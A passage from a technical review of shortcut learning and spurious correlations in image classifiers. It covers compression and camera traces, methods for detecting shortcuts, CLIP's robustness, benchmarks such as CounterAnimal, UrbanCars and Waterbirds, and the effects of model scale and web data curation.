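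Better support comes from a controlled experiment in which Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varied how many of its images used that setting. The more strongly the settings were linked to the classes, the more the compression traces interfered with recognition. The networks also revealed more about how much an image had been resized and what make of camera had taken it, although the researchers had manipulated only the compression.

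They tried two remedies on a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet. The first added colour changes, greyscale and blur to the training images. The second left the trained network alone and added a linear layer that makes the JPEG setting harder to predict from its features. In the table, interference is the difference in accuracy between the conditions where the trace helps and where it misleads:

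| Remedy | Make of camera identified | JPEG interference | Camera interference | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Altered training images | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

In most cases, the remedies cut the camera interference by roughly half or more, but they lowered accuracy by one to two points and left much of the trace in place. The altered training images also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. That gain may have little to do with cameras, since Hermann and colleagues found a similar gain from colour distortion and blur.

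Stojnić and colleagues say their results contradict the Whac-A-Mole finding, because reducing one trace also reduced the others. But compression, resizing and camera type all leave traces in the fine detail of an image, so a change that suppresses that detail can affect all three. A background and a stop sign have no similar feature in common. When Alavi added eight separate artificial cues to pictures of cats and dogs and randomised four of them, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on images where only some of the other four cues were misleading. Whether a remedy for one cue also works on others probably depends on how similar the cues are.

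### Looking for unknown shortcuts

Training data alone can't show which cues are spurious, because two cues that predict the label equally well in training can differ in how well they predict it in other data. Any search for spurious cues therefore needs outside information.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use boxes that people have drawn around the objects. A vision transformer can still process an image if some of its patches, or tokens, are missing. The method removes each of the 196 patches in turn and records how much the probability of the correct label falls, which is that patch's influence. It then computes

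score = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

A score above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the object. Among ImageNet pictures that three transformers all classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for a network trained with labels and 0.35 for DINO, which learns without them. The researchers found watermarks in several pictures with high scores. But the classes with the highest scores included ping-pong balls and hockey pucks, which may be so small that a network has to use the surroundings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the scores against known spurious correlations.

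The method would also miss cues inside the box, such as a chest drain lying over a lung. If a cue such as a lake or camera noise covers many patches, removing one patch may change very little.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start from a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and look for the different ways in which a model uses it:

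1. Train two more networks on data balanced by label and attribute. One, the reference network, predicts the label, and the other predicts the attribute.
2. For each test image, rank its regions by how much they contribute to the answer of each network, including the one under examination.
3. Remove from the rankings of the examined network and the attribute network whatever the reference network's ranking can explain. If the remainders are correlated, the examined network may be using regions associated with the attribute.
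4. Map which regions produce this correlation. Make a second map of the regions that the examined and reference networks share.
5. Sort the images into groups with similar pairs of maps.

For a transformer trained on CelebA, one group's ten most typical images were mostly of blond men, and the network misclassified nine of them. The groups also helped to find errors. When the researchers ranked new images by the error rates of the groups the images resembled, the top 20% contained well over 20% of the errors on every dataset. The researchers also weakened the shortcut regions inside a trained transformer, and at first strengthened the task regions as well. This narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst Waterbirds groups from 41.6 points to about 24.

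But the reference network, trained on balanced data, had a gap of only about 6 points. A developer with enough balanced data to train such a network would do better to use it. Achara and colleagues also have to examine one attribute at a time, and cues such as staining or scanner properties may be too spread out to isolate by region. The method can find locations and patterns that were not known in advance, but only for an attribute that someone has already named.

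Alavi tries to identify possible shortcuts automatically. A vision-language model describes the images that a classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, along with those it classifies most confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters", and the method tests each one by editing images. The method identified both cues in UrbanCars. It then reached 94.1% accuracy on the worst group when it changed those cues with the benchmark's own tools, compared with 20.0% for standard training. It reached 72.0% with edits from a generative model, and such edits did not help on CelebA. The method can also propose only cues that a captioning model can describe, which probably excludes camera traces.

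A suspected cue is harder to test when the dataset contains many. In Alavi's experiment with eight artificial cues, changing one rarely changed the predicted class, because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changes in the predicted class found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the classifier's score instead revealed all eight.

### Judging a remedy by the cue it targets

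A benchmark with one planted cue can show whether a remedy reduces reliance on that cue, but not whether the network will be more dependable on pictures with other cues. If UrbanCars had recorded only the backgrounds, subsampling would have appeared to solve the problem, with a background gap of +1.3. The fall from 87% to 56% on pictures with a misleading object would have gone undetected.

The same caution applies to background swapping. Roder and Schweighofer's dataset, Spurious Vehicles, varies only the setting around each vehicle. Their method's high score there is good evidence that it weakens the link with the setting, but little evidence of how it handles a logo on the door or a dealer's watermark. Single-cue benchmarks are still useful because they make it much easier to tell why a method works, and a remedy that fails on the cue it targets isn't worth testing further.

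A fairer test would include at least one cue that the remedy does not target and report accuracy for every group. Worst-group accuracy alone would not be enough, since in Alavi's model it never falls as a remedy covers more cues, even when accuracy on common groups does. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) partly meets these requirements by testing models on UrbanCars, which has two planted cues, as well as CelebA, which has one recorded cue. Both UrbanCars cues lie outside the car, so a developer worried about marks on the object itself, or about the camera, would need to add those to the test.

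## Web-scale training data and its curation

The remedies described so far mostly change datasets of a few thousand to about a million images, often after someone has noticed a suspicious cue. Training on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web might make such changes unnecessary. In a collection that large, water appears behind swans, but also behind ferries, bridges, swimmers and dogs. No background identifies a single label, so a network has to learn what the objects look like. The compression account of Marty and colleagues supports this argument, since a shortcut fails more often on more varied data.

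A background can still help a network choose between similar labels. Suppose 80% of polar bear photographs show snow or ice, compared with 10% of brown bear photographs. Seeing snow or ice then multiplies the odds of a polar bear over a brown bear by eight, no matter how many other things appear against the same background. Ten times as many photographs in the same proportions would leave that factor unchanged, so variety helps only if it changes the proportions.

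### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained the first CLIP model on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers. Training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of n images with their captions.
2. Compute sᵢⱼ, the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, for every combination.
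3. For each image, turn the similarities into probabilities over the captions. For each caption, do the same over the images.
4. Adjust both encoders to make the true pairs more probable.

The loss is

L = −(1/2n) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(k·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k·sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(k·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k·sⱼᵢ) ) ]

where k is a scale factor that the model learns, with a maximum of 100. At that maximum, small differences matter a great deal. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the only other one, its own caption gets a probability of 0.88.

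The loss used to train on image-caption pairs, like the loss in standard training, does not specify which part of the picture matters. If most captions that mention swans accompany pictures that show water, the image encoder can lower the loss by encoding the water.

To classify an image x, a user writes a description t_c for each label c, such as "a photo of a swan", and picks the label whose description is most similar:

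f(x) = argmax over c of cos( image encoder(x), text encoder(t_c) )

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. A zero-shot classifier cannot learn the shortcuts in Waterbirds' training set, but it keeps any it learned from web data.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

ImageNetV2 is a set of test photographs that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on it, while the original CLIP models lost about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons for the difference: the number of training images, the kinds of images, their captions, the written descriptions used at test time, and the loss function.

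A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so they measured effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the captions and another on the usual class labels, using the same images. The network trained on captions was no more robust than expected. They also trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without a language model, using class names found in the captions as labels. It performed about as well as one trained with CLIP's method. Earlier work had shown that randomly shrinking a training set doesn't change effective robustness, so they concluded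 that the robustness came from the variety of the images. Captions help mainly by removing the need to label images by hand.

Images that closely resemble those in the tests explain only a small part of the advantage of web collections. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed such images from a collection of 200 million until it was no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. The largest relative loss of accuracy was about 11%, on sketches.

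Recent work also suggests that language alone does little against shortcuts. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) inserted part of a pretrained language model into an image classifier and trained it on Waterbirds. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose only from 12.5% to 20.2%.

### Animals in unusual places

The tests that made CLIP look robust were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed a test around CLIP's own weaknesses. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. Then they ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each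 animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The test, CounterAnimal, contains 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The small CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard groups. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, for two sizes of vision transformer:

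| Training data | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DataComp-1B, filtered | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B, filtered | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Five times as much LAION data barely helped, while larger models and more strictly filtered data did.

A medium-sized ImageNet network lost only 10.0 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these cues. The smaller loss is partly a result of the test's design, because they chose animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. A test built from an ImageNet network's failures would probably favour CLIP. CounterAnimal is therefore better evidence that CLIP has its own shortcuts than that ImageNet is safer to train on.

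Wang and colleagues tested whether captions that mention the background help CLIP to separate it from the object. They used nine kinds of object, each of which had a particular background colour in 80% of the training images. Fine-tuning CLIP on captions that named both the object and the colour made it no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did.

It is less clear that the background causes the drop on CounterAnimal. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) blocked one region of each photograph at a time to see which regions a medium CLIP model relied on. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the researchers traced only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background. These background errors affected 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in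 error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method could miss some of the background's influence, because a model might identify a spotted cat from its coat and then use the scenery to decide which species it is, as in the example of the two bears. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for two strong CLIP models, gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed when the researchers masked the background. The hard photographs must therefore differ in other ways too, perhaps in the animals' poses.

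Agarwal and colleagues also used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. The medium model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though some edits may have damaged the objects. The researchers then compared four large CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. The background accounted for 16% to 17% of errors in all four. When the objects were smaller, it accounted for 35.5% of errors in the model trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs and about 30% in the other three. Better data seems to have reduced reliance on the background only slightly in this comparison.

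### A comparison of 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos ran the largest test so far in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026). They took 194 public models and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, on CelebA's hair-colour task and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated:

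| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models did better on UrbanCars pictures where both cues matched the car (a correlation of 0.52 between model size and performance), but hardly better where both cues were misleading (0.16). Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models mainly get better at using context.

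Larger models are often trained on better data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 such pairs, the larger model's accuracy on ImageNet was 2.6 points higher on average, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13.

The average loss of 4.2 points comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two model families trained on WebLI, a Google collection. Their nine model pairs lost 14.9 points on average, while the other 17 gained 1.5. In every SigLIP comparison, going from the base size to the large size lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 48 points. None of the other families' comparisons included that step, so either the family or the step could be responsible. The results also vary erratically with size, as four models trained on LAION's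 2 billion image-text pairs scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest. Increasing model size is evidently an unreliable remedy, but the evidence that it does harm is weak.

Some of this variation may have little to do with shortcuts. The researchers used descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car" for urban cars and "a photo of a truck car" for country cars. A model biased towards "truck" in every picture will do badly on some group of urban cars whatever the background. With 80 different phrasings, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still low.

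The correlation with data size also needs care, because very small collections seem to contribute a lot to it. CommonPool is a set of loosely filtered web collections in four sizes:

| Image–text pairs | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Models trained on the smallest collection recognise almost nothing, so their failures on UrbanCars are weak evidence about shortcuts. As the training data grew from one billion pairs to 12.8 billion, ImageNet accuracy kept rising but worst-group accuracy did not. Similarly, more LAION data barely helped on CounterAnimal. The models in the four rows also differ in size, but there is little reason in these results to expect that another tenfold increase in data would remove the remaining shortcuts.

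### How people curate web data

Most of these collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp* (2023) extracted images with their accompanying text, used existing CLIP models to score how well each text matched its image, and filtered the pairs by those scores.

*Data Filtering Networks* (2023) describes a network trained specifically for filtering. It scores each image-text pair separately, and only pairs with good scores are kept. According to *Filter Like You Test* (2025), the researchers took a small CLIP model, trained it further on a private set of 350 million high-quality pairs, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs. Applying this filter to DataComp's pool of about 12 billion pairs produced DFN-2B.

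A filter that evaluates each image-text pair separately cannot balance a dataset. It could even strengthen a spurious correlation, because a CLIP model tends to give a lower image-caption match score to a polar bear on grass than to one on snow, so the filter may discard more of the exceptions. Yet models trained on DFN-2B had some of the smallest accuracy drops on CounterAnimal. The benefits of filtering, such as removing text unrelated to the image, apparently outweighed any such harm.

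Metadata balancing, used for a family of models called MetaCLIP, works differently:

1. Make a long list of keywords.
2. Find all the captions that contain each keyword.
3. Keep every pair for rare keywords, and a random sample of about t pairs for common ones. In the first version, t was 20,000.

*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this as adjusting how often each keyword occurs, but the method does not adjust how often keywords occur together with particular backgrounds. If a million captions mention swans and 95% of their pictures show water, about 95% of the pictures in a random sample of 20,000 will show water too. Balancing only the bird types in Waterbirds has the same limitation.

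### What explains the 25-point gap?

Sarridis and colleagues argue that curation matters more than model size. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers call unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point gap to "curation alone", but the models also differ in several other ways.

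*MobileCLIP2* (Faghri, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) describes DFNDR-2B, which adds to filtered image-text pairs both captions written by a model and the outputs of two strong CLIP models, which the model being trained learns to imitate. In a small version of the experiment, replacing DataComp data with DFN data raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.6% to 49.9%, and the additions then raised it to 63.0%. The additions improved ImageNet accuracy more than the better filtering did, but Faghri and colleagues did not measure worst-group accuracy.

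Models trained on DFN-2B without the additions averaged 62.8% on UrbanCars, only 8.7 points above those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, or about a third of the gap.

Model size also matters. Of the five models in the CommonCrawl-2.5B average, the two base-size ones scored 70.8% and 69.2%, and the three larger ones scored 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%. The DFNDR-2B models are small designs for phones, so the fairer comparison is with the base-size models, which trail them by only 8 to 10 points.

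CommonCrawl-2.5B may itself be filtered. The Hugging Face page for *metaclip h14 fullcc2.5b* describes a model made by applying MetaCLIP to 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs. These pairs are probably the same collection, in which case the comparison is between two curation methods.

Comparing models of the same size and family gives a less dramatic picture. These are worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars for base-size CLIP models, which divide each image into patches 16 or 32 pixels wide:

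| Training data | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% |

The supposedly unfiltered collection comes second in both columns. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B come from the same source, but only DataComp-1B was strictly filtered. Both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, although DataComp-1B is far ahead on ImageNet (77.3% to 54.0%) and CelebA (81.1% to 52.7%). Curation has clear benefits, but its effect on UrbanCars is less consistent and much smaller than 25 points. CounterAnimal provides better evidence that curation reduces reliance on shortcuts, because filtered data had an advantage there among models with the same architecture.

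### Waterbirds and dog breeds without training

Large models can do very badly on one test of background reliance and very well on another. On the worst Waterbirds group, CLIP scored 31.5% and Qwen3-VL 70.6%, and Roder and Schweighofer measured 38.0% for SAM 3. On the dog breeds of Spawrious, CLIP did much better and Qwen3-VL somewhat better, again without training on the dataset. The table compares their worst-group accuracies with the best result from any method that trained on the task:

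| Task | Best trained method | CLIP | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 93.3% | 79.6% | 72.8% |
| One-to-one, medium | 72.5% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| One-to-one, hard | 81.4% | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 92.6% | 92.4% | 85.7% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 78.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 66.7% | 79.9% | 73.8% |

Roder and Schweighofer's two reasons are that dogs are very common in web data and that a dog's breed has little connection with its surroundings there. People photograph corgis and labradors in much the same places, whereas most photographs of ducks show water. This fits the argument about proportions, that web data weakens a spurious correlation found only in one research dataset but preserves one found in people's photographs generally.

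The wording of the class descriptions may matter just as much. Roder and Schweighofer gave CLIP only the bare class names. CLIP seemed to have trouble with the Waterbirds categories themselves, possibly because few people caption a photograph "landbird", whereas "corgi" is common in captions. The same CLIP model, the largest of those trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs, is one of only six to rank in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars in the comparison of 194 models. The earlier *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on Waterbirds for OpenAI's much smaller CLIP. Differences in wording could explain much of the gap between the two Waterbirds results, but nobody has isolated their effect. *From What to How* (2025) found that richer descriptions made CLIP more robust, although the gain varied with the kind of error and was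 largest for misleading printed text.

Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell significantly without the instruction to ignore the background, so its score depends partly on the user already knowing which cue is misleading. Multimodal models have improved quickly since Qwen3-VL came out in 2025, so 70.6% is probably a poor guide to the newest models' scores. A fairer test would ask a model for the bird's species, work out from the answer whether it is a waterbird, and compare results with and without a warning about the background.
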